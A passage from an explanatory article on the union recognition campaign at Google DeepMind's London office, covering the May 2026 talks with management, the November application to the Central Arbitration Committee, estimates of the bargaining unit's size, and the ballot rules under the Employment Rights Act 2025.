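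Everyone Steinhorn interviewed disagreed and thought the London office had unusual leverage. Its researchers have rare skills, and DeepMind's human resources staff worry so much about people leaving that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years. The technology also changes so quickly that a replacement's training might be out of date by the time it was finished. Liguori said systems such as Gemini need people to maintain them continuously, so their makers "cannot afford strikes".

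Both accounts could be accurate, because Google's engineers in general may be easier to replace than DeepMind's researchers. The mass layoffs of 2023 frightened people across Google, while DeepMind kept its staff. However, the people who call these researchers indispensable are researchers or union supporters, and no strike has tested the claim. Turner had thought Google would hardly notice if 100 research engineers resigned.

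More people might take part in a strike than in the resignations Turner had in mind, because they could return to work afterwards, and the work would stop all at once. The union's weakness is that Google could move some of the urgent work to offices abroad. Nearly 200 signatures made up about 5% of DeepMind's staff in 2024, which implies a worldwide workforce of roughly 4,000. If the laboratory is still about that size, a London unit of 1,000 would be a quarter of it.

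Like the pessimists who spoke to Nolan, the union's supporters expect their leverage to shrink, but the two groups disagree about how much is left. The supporters told Steinhorn that staff should organise now, before companies say that automation can replace researchers too.

Google began to give way on the lifetime ban on criticism after Liguori made it public, and some employees believe the bad publicity also made management more cautious towards the union. Google gave up little, though, and no government would punish it for letting former employees complain. The episode shows that embarrassment can still change Google's employment terms, but it is much weaker evidence that staff could make the company give up a defence contract.

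### From the May talks to the November application

British law gives an employer ten working days to answer a union's request for recognition. The unions wrote on 5 May, and DeepMind's senior managers replied on 19 May, the last day allowed. According to the Communication Workers Union, the managers rejected voluntary recognition but offered to continue discussions through the conciliation service Acas. Reuters reported that the offer opened a 20-working-day period for talks, which the two sides could agree to extend. Without an extension, it would have ended in mid-June.

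The talks did not produce an agreement, and the two sides describe them very differently. John Chadfield of the CWU told WIRED, in remarks that Bot Mutiny quoted, that management had "refused to come to the table". He also said it had left the matter to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". His objection was therefore to the seniority and attitude of the people Google sent to the meetings. Companies normally leave such talks to labour relations specialists, but they were unlikely to have the authority to discuss Google's military customers.

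DeepMind's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, told WIRED that the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had consistently listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who opposed one. He said Google respected employees' right to make an informed decision about joining. Union supporters, however, told Steinhorn that DeepMind had at first tried to discourage them by arguing that unions were undemocratic. Neither side has published minutes, so outsiders cannot judge how seriously Google took the talks.

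While this dispute continued, Google agreed to let a different union, Prospect, speak to staff in its British offices. The agreement came within days of a new legal right for unions to enter workplaces taking effect in the autumn, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters after a change in the law* (Stan, 2026) reported that the offices include the one at King's Cross in London. Access lets a union recruit but gives it no right to bargain, so the agreement did not show that Google had changed its mind about recognition.

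The CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee on Thursday 12 November. The organisers emailed all UK staff that day to ask them to vote in the ballot they expected in the coming months. "We want a say in how AI is developed and deployed," they wrote, although compulsory recognition would not by itself give them that say. They also hoped staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain would follow their example.

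The Central Arbitration Committee first decides whether an application may proceed, and it accepts most of them, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). It then settles who belongs to the bargaining unit if the employer and the union cannot agree. A ballot may follow. In a recent case about security and reception staff in London, the committee took 29 days to decide whether to accept an application. At that pace, it would decide whether to accept the DeepMind application around 11 December.

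The later stages can take much longer. The CWU applied for recognition at the Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and more than a year later the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the union was not entitled to it. As of early December, no outlet had reported a decision on the DeepMind application, and staff were still expecting a ballot.

### Who would vote

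Published figures for the DeepMind bargaining unit range from about 1,000 to 1,200 people. Nolan reported "around 1,000" staff tied to the London office, the CWU "over 1,000", and The Verge Today "at least 1,000". Bot Mutiny, summarising WIRED, reported roughly 1,000 people in "product-focused roles". Steinhorn gave 1,200 and treated it as the size of the whole office.

The simplest explanation is rounding, since 1,200 is also "over 1,000". A unit limited to product-focused roles might also leave out some people who work in the building, and the office may have grown since May. No source explains the difference.

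The two sides may still disagree about who belongs in the bargaining unit. The CWU's technology branch also represents the UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and could not agree with the foundation on whether to include managers. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reported that the committee had scheduled a hearing for 29 October solely to decide who was in the unit. A similar dispute at DeepMind could delay the ballot, and could change its result because managers may be less keen on a union than the people they manage.

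For the application to proceed, union members must make up at least 10% of the proposed unit, which means 100 people in a unit of 1,000 or 120 in one of 1,200. Until April 2026, unions also had to show that most of the unit would probably favour recognition, which is why Unite's petition had asked non-members to sign. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that requirement.

The application also helps in estimating the missing membership figures. When most of the people in a unit already belong to the union, the committee normally orders recognition without a ballot. The unions asked for a ballot, so probably fewer than half of the staff were members. If the unions judged their own position correctly, they had between 100 and 600 members in November. This wide range comes from the legal tests, not from the vague counts in the press.

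The 2025 Act also lowered the threshold for winning a recognition vote. A union used to need a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole unit, or 480 people out of 1,200. Now it needs only a majority of the votes cast, so if 300 people voted, 151 could secure recognition for the whole unit. The organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half the office would vote. A high turnout would help them because Google could more easily ignore the ethical demands of a union that few employees had voted for.

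Staff who oppose the union can vote too. Hewett's remark that Google had listened to them is almost the only public evidence that they exist, and he did not say how many there were or what they objected to. They might support the Pentagon deal, or they might share the organisers' worries but doubt that collective bargaining is the way to address them. If opponents win the vote, the unions will generally have to wait three years before applying again for the same group.
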